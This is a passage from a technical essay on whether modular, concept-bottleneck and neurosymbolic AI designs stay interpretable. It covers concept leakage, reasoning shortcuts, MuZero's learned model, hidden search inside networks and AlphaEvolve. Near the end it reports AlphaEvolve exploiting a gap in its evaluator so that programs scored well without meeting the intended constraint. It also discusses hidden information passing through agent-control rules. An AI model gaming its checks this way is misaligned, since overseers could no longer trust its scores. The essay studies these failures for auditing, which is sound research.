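| Sokoban networks (Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues) | None | Solving levels | Search |
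| Leela's network (Jenner and colleagues; Cruz) | Tree search | Matching the results of tree search, and predicting the winner | Look-ahead, possibly search |
| Chess transformer (Ruoss and colleagues) | One move deep | Matching Stockfish's evaluations | Not examined |
| Missing case | Tree search | Predicting the winner only | Unknown |

In a controlled comparison, researchers would train networks of the same design on the same positions, some with a hand-written search around them and some without. They would also vary whether the networks learned from the search's results, and could then use the same probes and patching on all of them. Existing chess programs can't replace this experiment because they differ in too many other ways. Leela's value output learns only from who won, but it shares most of its layers with the policy, so nobody can tell which of the two produced the look-ahead.

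The household robot is closer to the missing case than to Leela, because its world model learns from recordings of what happened and is not trained to predict the planner's choices. But engineers might train a second network to imitate the planner, for example if the planner was too slow for a busy kitchen. Training would then reward that network for looking ahead, as it does Leela's.

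## Do modules and named concepts keep to their assigned roles?

The names of the household robot's modules reflect what its designers intended, but end-to-end training rewards only the final output. Suppose a perception network *g* turns an image *x* into a few numbers, and a second network *f* turns those numbers into an answer. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a single error,

*L*( *f*(*g*(*x*)), *y* )

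where *y* is the right answer. Nothing in this expression refers to the job that engineers gave *g*, so any change to *g* that *f* can undo leaves the error as it was.

Suppose the engineers meant one of those numbers to be the distance to the nearest child in metres. If the perception network doubles the distance and the next network halves it again, the robot behaves the same in training. But a hand-written rule might use the same number to slow the robot whenever a child is within 2 metres. A child 1.5 metres away then registers as 3 metres away, and the robot doesn't slow down. Engineers could prevent this error by also training the perception network on measured distances, which would penalize it when the number differs from the measured distance.

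### Modules that don't divide the work

Designers often hope that several modules trained together will divide up a task by themselves. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested this on synthetic tasks for which they knew the right division. In the simplest kind, each example consists of two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a rule number *c*. The right answer is

*y* = *α*<sub>c</sub>*x*₁ + *β*<sub>c</sub>*x*₂

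For example, rule 1 might be 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ and rule 2 might be *x*₁ − 3*x*₂. The tasks had between 2 and 32 equally common rules, and each system had as many modules as rules. Ideally, each module would learn one rule.

Each modular system's output was a weighted sum of its modules' outputs, and the researchers compared three ways of setting the weights. In the ordinary system, the modules learned the weights from the whole input. In a guided system, a separate network learned them from the rule number alone, so *x*₁ and *x*₂ couldn't affect the weights. In a perfectly specialized system, the researchers fixed the weights so that each rule always went to its own module. In total, they trained about 20,000 models, including single networks without modules.

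The perfectly specialized system performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular system usually beat the single network, but often only slightly, and with few rules the single network sometimes did better. End-to-end training therefore didn't find a division of labour that would have improved the results.

Part of the problem was collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing while others handle several rules. In one example with four rules, one module was never active and another handled two. Mittal and colleagues measured the worst case as 1 − *R* × *p*<sub>min</sub>, where *R* is the number of modules and *p*<sub>min</sub> is the least-used module's share of the work. With four modules, the measure is 0 if they share the work equally, 0.6 if the least-used one does 10% of it, and 1 if that module is idle. Collapse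 got worse as the number of rules grew. It was less severe in the guided system than in the ordinary one, but still occurred.

The researchers suggested penalizing uneven use of the modules during training as a possible remedy, but did not test it. But using modules equally doesn't guarantee that they specialize. If a system sent examples to modules at random, it would use them all equally, and none would have a distinct role.

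The tasks were small, with unlimited data and generic training settings, so the amount of collapse may be quite different in large systems. But they were also unusually favourable to modules, since every example was labelled with its rule and there were exactly as many modules as rules.

### Why an almost correct division can fail

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical explanation. Imagine eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour, with two possible values for each. Each object also has a unique feature, such as its position. A module meant to report colour could read it from the colour input, memorize which positions hold red objects, or do some of both. All of these solutions fit the training data.

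The researchers worked out exactly how gradient descent trains deep linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only weighted sums. These networks learn the strongest patterns of variation in the data fastest. An object's colour always occurs with its identifying feature, so both belong to the same pattern and the network learns them together. If each object has *k* identifying features as strong as the colour input, the equations imply that a module trained only to report colour takes *k*/(8 + *k*) of its answer from the object's identity, which is one-ninth when *k* is 1 and half when *k* is 8.

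The part that depends on identity is useless for an object that wasn't in the training data. A module given only size, shape and colour could learn the rule from far fewer examples. Three of the eight objects, chosen at random, are enough to determine the rule 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time. Learning what the identifying features mean requires all eight objects.

Only a network with two completely separate paths, one for the shared features and one for the identifying features, learned the clean solution. Separating the outputs while leaving the identifying features in the input helped only partly. Grouping even one output that depended on identity with the others made the network behave as if it had no modules.

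Jarvis and colleagues found a similar effect in a nonlinear network that read three-digit numbers from images. One set of labels gave each digit separately, and another treated each of the 1,000 numbers as its own category. The network read the digits in new images much better when the two sets of labels had separate layers.

In their example from ordinary images, a module meant to recognize the colour red is trained on many pictures of Ferraris. It may learn to respond to the Ferrari logo, or to look for features of cars when somebody asks it to find a red ball. To avoid this, designers would have to ensure that the only consistent correlation in the module's training data is the one it is supposed to learn, which requires knowing in advance how the task should be divided.

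This standard is strict because it counts any influence from the wrong features as a failure. A colour module that takes a ninth of its answer from position may still name the colour of most new objects correctly. Imperfect specialization makes a module's name partly wrong, which matters more the more heavily the module relies on the wrong features.

### What MuZero's model has learned

Like the household robot, MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2020, combines a learned model with a hand-written search. The model takes an internal description of the current position and a possible action, and computes a reward and a description of the next position. Standard training adjusts all the networks together, but never compares that description with the real next position. It checks only whether the rewards, expected future score and suggested moves computed from the description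 are right.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's learned model in two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and in the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total that the real game would have given. The model was accurate over short spans for actions that MuZero was likely to take. Its errors grew with the length of the sequence, and were larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also badly misjudged the better strategies that MuZero learned later, and a search can't discover a good strategy if the model gives it a bad score.

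The researchers then ran the search without learned suggestions about which moves to try. In Cart Pole, it did much worse with the learned model than with the game's true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely with the learned model.

MuZero nevertheless plays well, partly because its learned suggestions keep the search on familiar ground. At each step, the search tries the action with the highest value of

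*Q* + *c* *π* √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the action's estimated value so far, *π* is the probability that the network suggests for it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the number of tries for all actions together. The factor *c* starts at about 1.25 and grows very slowly. After 100 tries, an untried action to which the network gives a probability of 1% has a bonus of about 0.13. If the search instead treated four actions as equally likely, the bonus would be about 3.1. The search therefore spends little time on actions the network considers unlikely, which are the ones the model judges worst. He and colleagues checked this in Cart Pole and found that the model's errors were indeed smaller when the suggestions guided the search.

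Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with an added decoder that turned its internal descriptions back into pictures. In Go and Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row, the pictures were accurate for a few moves ahead and blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects blurred or disappeared. The search also explored impossible positions, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after the game had ended. MuZero still predicted the result of a Gomoku game accurately for about ten moves past its end.

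MuZero's planning corrects some of its model's errors by averaging many estimates, but averaging can't remove errors in the same direction. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 steps were much closer to the right value than single estimates, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no difference, although the errors stayed within limits. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, MuZero scored worse once the search used thousands of simulations per move. Guei and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated in these searches.

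These results cast doubt on the label "model of the environment". He et al. speculate that the network may matter mainly because it gives MuZero a richer way to represent values and moves. An auditor who used the network to predict the results of unusual actions by MuZero would get the least reliable answers for the most unusual ones. The household robot's world model fits its name better, because it is trained by comparing each prediction with what the camera recorded next. But it may also be unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the recordings.

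### How a named concept can carry something else

Designers can also name the individual numbers that pass between modules. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "has wings" and "has a black beak", and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A person can inspect the concepts and correct any that are wrong, and the answer should improve. Designers often train both parts together to minimize

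*λ* × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answer)

where *λ* sets how much the concepts matter. If *λ* is 0, this is ordinary end-to-end training.

The first term rewards the model for making each number match its named concept. But Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that neither term penalizes the model for encoding other information in that number.

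Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common species of bird, both of which have wings. It scores "has wings" at 0.91 for the first species and 0.97 for the second. A person who reads every score above 0.5 as "yes" sees two correct answers. But the next layer receives the exact score and can compute 100 × (score − 0.94), which is −3 for the first species and +3 for the second. The usual conversion to probabilities turns these into a 5% and a 95% chance that the bird belongs to the second species, so the model can tell the species apart using a concept that is true of both.

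Training favors this code because it lowers the total penalty unless *λ* is above about 20. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the two scores incur an average of 0.062, which is 0.032 more than scoring both birds at 0.97. But the penalty on the answer falls from 0.693, its value for guessing, to 0.049. Scores that were closer together would incur an even smaller penalty, provided the next layer magnified the difference more.

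Now suppose an expert looks at a bird of the first species, confirms that it has wings, and sets the score to exactly 1. The next layer computes 100 × 0.06 = 6, and the model switches from the correct answer to the second species, with more than 99% confidence.

This is an example of leakage, which occurs when

*I*(predicted concept; label) > *I*(true concept; label)

The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the species, because its value is always yes. The predicted score gives 1 bit, which is enough to determine the species. A predicted concept can also carry extra information about other concepts.

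*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a named concept in a medical model could come to carry information about something else. The model recommends cancer treatments from named features of a biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the named concepts. The number for tumour grade may then come to carry information about spread, and a doctor who corrects the grade will unknowingly change that information too.

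### Measurements of leakage

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both got about 99% of the concepts and answers right on a synthetic task. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. In further tests, raising *λ* reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Above a *λ* of about 10, models tended to learn the main task poorly or to leak more again.

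Almudévar and colleagues measured the percentage by which a model's internal numbers reduced uncertainty about facts that were relevant to the task but missing from the list of concepts. On the MPI3D dataset, the figure was 28.1% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, not far below the 35.0% for a network with no concepts. For photographs of birds, it was 3.8% for both. The concept models also kept some information irrelevant to the task, which suggests that part of the leakage remains because nothing in training removes it.

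The researchers then added a penalty that pulls each internal number towards a fixed value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training now directly penalizes variation around those values, such as the difference between the two birds.

| Dataset | Outside information, ordinary model | With the strictest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary model | With the strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
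| MPI3D (object shapes) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (object shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (bird species) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the listed concepts predict the answer poorly, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy must have come from information outside them. On CIFAR-10, even the strictest penalty removed almost none of this extra information.

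*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) exposes leakage by correcting a model's concepts and measuring how its accuracy changes. The model sorts pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. Given the right list of concepts, a standard concept bottleneck model improved from 84.5% to 92.0% when the researchers corrected all the concepts it was unsure of. When another AI model had labelled the concepts for training, the same kind of correction reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

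To find the cause, they replaced each model's scores with its own yes-or-no answers, so that 0.91 became 1. A person would read both versions as the same answers, yet accuracy fell about as much as before because the models had been relying on the exact scores.

Skirzyński and colleagues note that some software now uses the same layout to control AI agents. A language model answers fixed questions about a situation and gives a probability for each answer, and a written rule decides whether the agent may take its next action. If developers trained the language model on the final decisions and let the rule use exact probabilities, those probabilities could encode information beyond the answers. A rule that used only the yes-or-no answers would not receive the extra information in the probabilities.

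Leakage shows that a system contains hidden information, but not that it contains hidden search. The bird model turns an image into a score of 0.97 without proposing or comparing alternatives, so it needs only a heuristic. The leaked information also serves the designers' goal of identifying the species. Leakage is only indirectly relevant to hidden search. If a module did contain a search, a layer of named concepts might not stop its results from reaching the rest of the system.

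### Passing only yes or no

The obvious remedy is to round every score before it reaches the next layer. Both birds then score 1 for "has wings", and the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 is gone. The models that Parisini and colleagues call "hard" do this. Designers also train the two parts of these models separately, the first only to predict the concepts and the second only on true concept values. In tests on several datasets, these models had leakage scores close to zero.

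Training the concept predictor separately is also important. Twenty-two yes-or-no concepts allow about 4 million combinations of answers, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own code. If errors in the final answer could influence the concept predictor, it might learn to get borderline concepts wrong in ways that identified the species. The penalty for wrong concepts would discourage this but might not prevent it.

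Rounding also can't ensure that a concept means what its name suggests, and symbols can acquire the wrong meanings even under correct logical rules.

The main drawback of the remedy is that it reduces accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. In one version of the fictional robot task, 40% of the test robots had types of feet that were missing from the list. The researchers corrected every listed concept, but this could not supply the missing foot types, and the standard model still classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

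### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a useful model often needs some leakage. In one experiment with bird photographs and only 22 concepts, a model designed to avoid leakage identified 48% of the birds correctly. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers identified 73% and predicted the named concepts almost equally well.

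The leaky model also gave better answers when people corrected its concepts, but only because of an extra training step that replaces all the predicted concepts with their true values and penalizes any error in the resulting answer. The model therefore has to learn to use corrected concepts, while the unnamed numbers supply what the concepts leave out. Without this step, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

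Espinosa Zarlenga then looked at the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model shared 4.3 of these with the model designed to avoid leakage, but 2.0 without the extra training step. Two models designed to avoid leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly and respond to correction. It is weaker evidence of transparency, because the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from 500 unnamed numbers. Comparing the largest weights doesn't reveal what those numbers contribute. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the concepts only partly explain a leaky model's answers, but replies that the same concepts would explain no more in a model without leakage, which would also be less accurate.

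That reply is persuasive for identifying birds, but less so for the household robot's "stop requested" variable, where people need to know everything that can affect the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves aside the concern that leakage may help a model exploit accidental correlations, on the grounds that this is a problem for neural networks in general.

Leakage also doesn't always make up for missing concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that pass extra information from the image to the final answer. One of them encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, which a probe trained on those robots could read with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on familiar feet scored between 30% and 90%, so a model trained on familiar robots couldn't reliably use the information. With an incomplete list of concepts, none of the three designs outperformed an ordinary network, even after perfect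 corrections.

If designers allow information beyond the named concepts, it is easier to audit in a separate set of unnamed numbers than in small variations in the score for "has wings". Engineers can block the unnamed numbers and measure how much the system's answers change, although the named scores may still carry extra information.

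## Do correct logical rules make a neural network use symbols correctly?

Rounding a concept's score to yes or no stops most leakage, but the rounded value can still stand for the wrong thing. Neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network supplies symbols to logical rules, are good for studying this problem because people wrote the rules and can check that they are correct.

### From image to answer

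Most of the research concerns neurosymbolic predictors, which answer a fixed question about each input. A simple one for a self-driving car works like this:

1. A neural network takes in a camera image and outputs a probability for each symbol, such as 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian".
2. A written rule requires the car to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The system adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols that require a stop. If it treats the two symbols as independent, the total is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92.
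3. During training, gradient descent adjusts the network to raise the probability of the right answer.

The probability that training tries to raise is

P(answer | image) = Σ P(symbols | image)

where the sum runs over every combination of symbols that gives the right answer under the rules. The training data usually contain only images and answers, because it is expensive to label every symbol in every image. So the formula rewards the network for a correct "stop", whichever symbol led to it.

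Advocates of this approach expect it to make AI easier to trust. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) that symbolic AI is transparent and understandable to humans, and so avoids the "black box" problem of neural networks. The rule about stopping is transparent in this way, but whether the whole system is depends on what leads the network to apply the symbol "red light".

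### Right answers from wrong symbols

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a neurosymbolic predictor gives accurate answers that obey the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols.

Suppose the input is a pair of handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the rule is exclusive-or, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every digit wrong, but the answer is always right because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

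Similarly, if the car's network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops, but an explanation based on the symbols will cite a red light that isn't there.

Even an exhaustive set of perfectly labelled images doesn't prevent this, because the correct network and the faulty one give the same answer to every image. They have the same training error, so reducing that error by gradient descent doesn't favour the correct one. The problem arises because several combinations of symbols lead to the same answer, even when the rule is correct. Both rules here are correct, since cars should stop for both red lights and pedestrians, and exclusive-or is defined as it should be.

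The network can also satisfy a rule by never reporting that the rule's condition is met. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a rule of the form "if P, then Q" holds whenever P is false. A network that always reports "not P" therefore obeys the rule without learning anything about Q. The danger is greatest when the rules provide most of the training signal. For example, a household robot trained mainly to obey "if the cup contains liquid, keep it away from electronics" could do so by never detecting liquid.

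### Counting the wrong readings

Researchers can count the possible shortcuts before they train anything. Let *g* be the true combination of symbols in an image, *α*(*g*) the combination that the network reports, and *β* the rules, which turn symbols into an answer. The number of shortcuts is the number of functions *α* for which

*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every *g* in the training data

minus one, for the correct reading.

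Two binary digits have four combinations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible functions from the true digits to the digits the network reports. Under exclusive-or, 00 and 11 both give 0, so the network can report either pair as 00 or 11 without changing the answer. The same is true of 01 and 10, which both give 1. So 2² × 2² = 16 functions always give the right answer, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way, it has only four options: read it correctly, swap 0 and 1, always report 0, or always report 1. Only the first two always give the right answer, so swapping is the only shortcut left.

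The number of shortcuts grows quickly when many combinations of symbols share an answer. Suppose the car may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Seven of the eight combinations then require a stop. If all eight occur in the data and the network reads the scene as a whole, there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts. By contrast, a task with the rule *y* = 2*c*₁ + *c*₂, where both symbols are 0 or 1, has no shortcuts, because each answer comes from only one combination.

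Counting by hand soon becomes impossible. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool that rewrites the question as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats shortcuts as a constraint problem and examines when the rules alone determine the intended meanings.

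These methods show which shortcuts are possible, but not how likely a network is to learn them. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits. In 94 of 40,000 evaluations, a network misread the digits but the answer was still right. All 94 involved multiplication by zero, where the other digit can be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like 0, all such errors involved multiplication by 7 instead. Other products can also be ambiguous, since 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, but confusing those pairs requires misreading both digits. Most of the 94 were probably ordinary mistakes hidden by the rule, since independent misreadings at the networks' own error rates would have produced about two-thirds as many.

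### When the symbols are used again

Shortcuts do no harm if people only need accurate answers to the original question, but they become dangerous when engineers reuse the symbols. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the example of moving the car's network to an ambulance, which is allowed to drive through a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The unchanged network reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on, even though the rules for both vehicles are correct.

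*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) first named the problem while studying systems that reuse the same symbols across a series of tasks. It argued that shortcuts can affect any neurosymbolic design whose training does not measure the quality of the symbols. A mistake can also spread to new symbols. If engineers retrain the car to stop at stop signs, the network may add stop signs to its already muddled "red light" symbol.

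Formal verification is another form of reuse. It has the same weak point as the household robot's stop rule, because a proof about "pedestrian" covers only the pedestrians that the network detects.

### The gap between answers and symbols

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured how often shortcuts occur in three ways of combining networks with rules. DeepProbLog adds up probabilities as in the formula above. Semantic Loss lets a network produce the answer itself and penalizes it during training if its symbols and the right answer don't fit the rules. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

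In one experiment, researchers trained models on exclusive-or with three bits and on the addition of two handwritten digits, using data that included every possible combination of symbols. For each method, they trained models until they had 30 that fitted the answers almost perfectly. All of these exclusive-or models had learned shortcuts, as had 83% to 100% of the addition models, depending on the method. When the networks had to process each bit or digit separately, none of the models learned shortcuts. For three bits, separate processing rules out even swapping 0 and 1, because flipping all three bits changes the answer.

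Separate processing was not enough when the data were incomplete. MNIST-EvenOdd again involves adding two handwritten digits, but the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. This creates shortcuts. For example, if the data contained only the pairs 0 + 6 and 2 + 8, a network that classifies both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, would get both sums right.

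The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a model misses something or reports something that isn't there.

| Task | Method | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

A symbol score near zero is much worse than guessing. The networks distinguished many of the digits but systematically assigned them the wrong labels.

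BDD-OIA consists of real dashcam images, with 21 yes-or-no symbols and four possible actions. The gap is harder to interpret here because the symbols themselves are difficult to recognize. Even a network trained directly on labels for every symbol scored only 60.3, so shortcuts probably account for at most about 21 points of the shortfall. That is still a large loss for a system whose explanations depend on its symbols.

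### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers. Bortolotti and colleagues call this the only general and certain way to avoid shortcuts. In the driving task, labeling the symbols raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39.4 to 60.5, but its answer score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. In the worst case, guaranteeing that there are no shortcuts requires labels for every combination of symbols, and 20 yes-or-no symbols have more than a million combinations.

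Labelling only a few symbols may achieve little. When Marconato and colleagues labelled two of the ten digits in MNIST-EvenOdd, the symbol score stayed below 1 for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks and reached 21.5 for Semantic Loss. When they also added a penalty that encourages a network to use all its symbols about equally often, the scores rose to 88.0 for DeepProbLog and 98.6 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 41.5 for Semantic Loss. The penalty needs no labels, but it would be misleading in a task where some symbols are rare.

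A few labels can help much more if the network has to use them as reference points. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained networks to represent each image as a list of numbers and give it the label of the nearest labelled example, or of the nearest average of several examples. An unlabelled 4 then has to resemble the labelled 4 as well as give the right sum. With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's symbol score on MNIST-EvenOdd rose from 4 to 96. On a task with coloured shapes, it rose from 25 to 94, but only to 42 when two of the symbols had no labelled example.

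The same method helped much less with driving. With 126 fully labelled images, the symbol score rose from 8 to 16. That baseline is far below the 39.4 in the earlier experiment, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Handwritten digits fall into neat clusters, but a street scene can contain many symbols at once, some of them small or half hidden.

Another remedy is to train one network on several tasks that share symbols. A network that reads both 0 and 2 as 1 gets 0 + 2 right, but gets 0 × 2 wrong. In a test on a small set of digit pairs, Marconato and colleagues obtained symbol scores of 0.0 with addition alone, between 38 and 78 with multiplication alone, and above 98 with both. This requires no symbol labels, but somebody has to find extra tasks that expose the shortcuts and supply the answers for each one. A second task can fail to expose a shortcut. Suppose the training pairs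 are 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and the second task is to say whether the first digit is larger. A network that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 still gets every answer right.

Engineers can also add a decoder trained to rebuild the image from the symbols and information about handwriting style. If the first network labels both 2 and 5 as 4, the decoder lacks the information to redraw the right digit. But a network that consistently swaps two digits loses no information, so the decoder can learn to draw the right images from the swapped labels. On MNIST-EvenOdd, adding a decoder alone left all the symbol scores at 0.1 or below. The decoder also adds computation to training, and rebuilding a whole street scene is far harder than redrawing a digit.

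Some recent systems take their symbols from models already trained on huge collections of captioned images. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept-RuleNet* that symbols derived only from a task's labels are weakly connected to what the images show. Their system finds visual concepts in the training images, has a language model turn them into rules, and uses another model to judge how strongly each symbol is present. This gives the symbols meanings from outside the task, which the task's answers alone can't provide. But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* warns that models trained on captioned images sometimes get even basic visual concepts wrong.

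### Stating the uncertainty

If no practical remedy removes a shortcut, the system can at least flag which symbols are doubtful. An ordinary neurosymbolic predictor tends to give very high confidence even to symbols it has learned incorrectly. The BEARS method trains several networks on the same task and pushes them to learn different meanings for the symbols. One network may label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for both symbols, but high confidence for "green light", which the networks all label the same way.

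According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, five to ten networks are enough in practice. The shortcuts remain, and the extra networks take more computation, but people can use the uncertainty to decide which symbols to label first. In tests, choosing labels this way improved the symbols with fewer labels than older methods.

A single network often can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because many designs treat the symbols as independent. Suppose the digits are 1 and 0 and the rule is exclusive-or. A network that can't tell the correct reading from the swapped one should give a probability of 0.5 to "10" and 0.5 to "01". If it has to give a separate probability for each digit, the best it can do is 0.5 for each. But then all four readings get a probability of 0.25, including "11" and "00", which lead to the wrong answer. NeSyDM, a newer method, avoids this by filling in the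 symbols a few at a time, so later ones can depend on earlier ones.

### Does the perception network have room to search?

The written rules constrain the symbols only through the answer, so they leave much of the network's computation unconstrained. But a wrong symbol isn't evidence that the network is running a search. The network that swaps 0 and 1 needs the same computation as a correct one, except that its two outputs are exchanged, and a heuristic is enough to produce either result.

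A wrong symbol can make an observer suspect that a system contains a learned optimizer with its own objective, even when the symbol is the only mistake. In one game, an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Because the order doesn't matter, a network can swap the symbols for the two objects without losing any reward. If engineers later gave those symbols to a hand-written planner and set the gem as its goal, it would search for the best route to the pickaxe.

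A network that receives the whole input can do more hidden computation. In one of the 15 shortcuts for exclusive-or, the network outputs 01 for both 01 and 10, and 00 for both 00 and 11. To do this, it has to compute the exclusive-or before the rule receives any symbols, so the rule only translates a code. Marconato and colleagues found something similar in the driving experiments. For some actions, the network produced the same combination of symbols for every scene that called for that action. It had apparently made part of the decision that the readable rules were supposed to make.

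Heuristics are probably enough for a decision such as "stop". But suppose the rules determine whether a robot can push a box to the door of a crowded room, and training supervises only the answer. A network that sees the whole room could learn to solve the problem itself and then output whatever symbols produce the right answer. The Sokoban networks learned to search to solve a similar problem. Perception networks usually process each image in a single pass, which makes a long search harder, although Leela's network does some look-ahead in one pass. If such a search did develop, training would favour it because it finds the answers the designers asked for.

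None of these experiments tested for search inside the perception network. One neurosymbolic method, abductive learning, searches for symbols that would explain the right answer, but programmers wrote that search and it runs only during training.

A network that processes each digit separately can't compute their sum, so separate processing limits hidden reasoning as well as shortcuts. This is harder to arrange for a street scene, because engineers usually need another network to find the objects first, and that network processes the whole image.

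## Is a program found by machine readable because it is code?

A neurosymbolic system keeps its rules in code and much of its learned content in a neural network. Program synthesis puts the learned content into code too, so people can read it line by line.

Both the system that proposes programs and the programs themselves can still be opaque. The proposing system is now usually a large language model, whose weights are as hard to read as those of any other large network. The program it writes can run without the model. If a language model wrote a rule for how the household robot should load a dishwasher, engineers could check the rule without understanding the model, provided they could understand the rule.

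### One round of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents the newer system as an agent that combines evolutionary computation with code generation by language models. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied experts using AlphaEvolve, a user describes the problem in words and supplies a simple first program. The user normally also writes an evaluator, which is ordinary code that scores every program.

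Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They explain the idea with a puzzle about 50 points. The aim is to draw as many links between the points as possible without creating a closed loop of three or four links. One round could go like this:

1. The system picks a few of the better-scoring programs from its collection. Each of them draws links by some rule.
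2. It puts their code into a prompt, together with any advice from the user.
3. The language model writes a changed version. For example, it might replace random links with links that follow an arithmetical pattern.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, counts the links, and subtracts a penalty for every forbidden loop.
5. The program and its score go into the collection, and the next round begins.

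FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, using millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines with only thousands of samples.

This cycle is the base optimizer, as gradient descent is for a neural network. It selects only for the score, so clarity counts only if the evaluator measures it. AlphaEvolve can also exploit gaps in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues describe cases in which it did so because the evaluator was supposed to check that a quantity was positive everywhere but checked only at separate points. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

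### Programs that worked before anyone knew why

The mathematician Geordie Williamson and his collaborators used both systems to study permutations, the possible orderings of *n* objects. These orderings form a network in which a line joins two orderings if swapping two objects turns one into the other. The researchers wanted to know how large a hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube, fits inside this network. The evaluator averaged the size of the hypercubes that a program built for *n* from 10 to 50.

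Williamson (2026) recounts in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that AlphaEvolve overnight produced a program that did much better than anything before it and seemed to work for every *n*. Nobody on the team understood why. They spent several days "decompiling" the program, the programmers' term for turning machine code back into something a person can follow. The result was a natural construction whose dimension grows like *n* log *n*, within a constant factor of the best possible.

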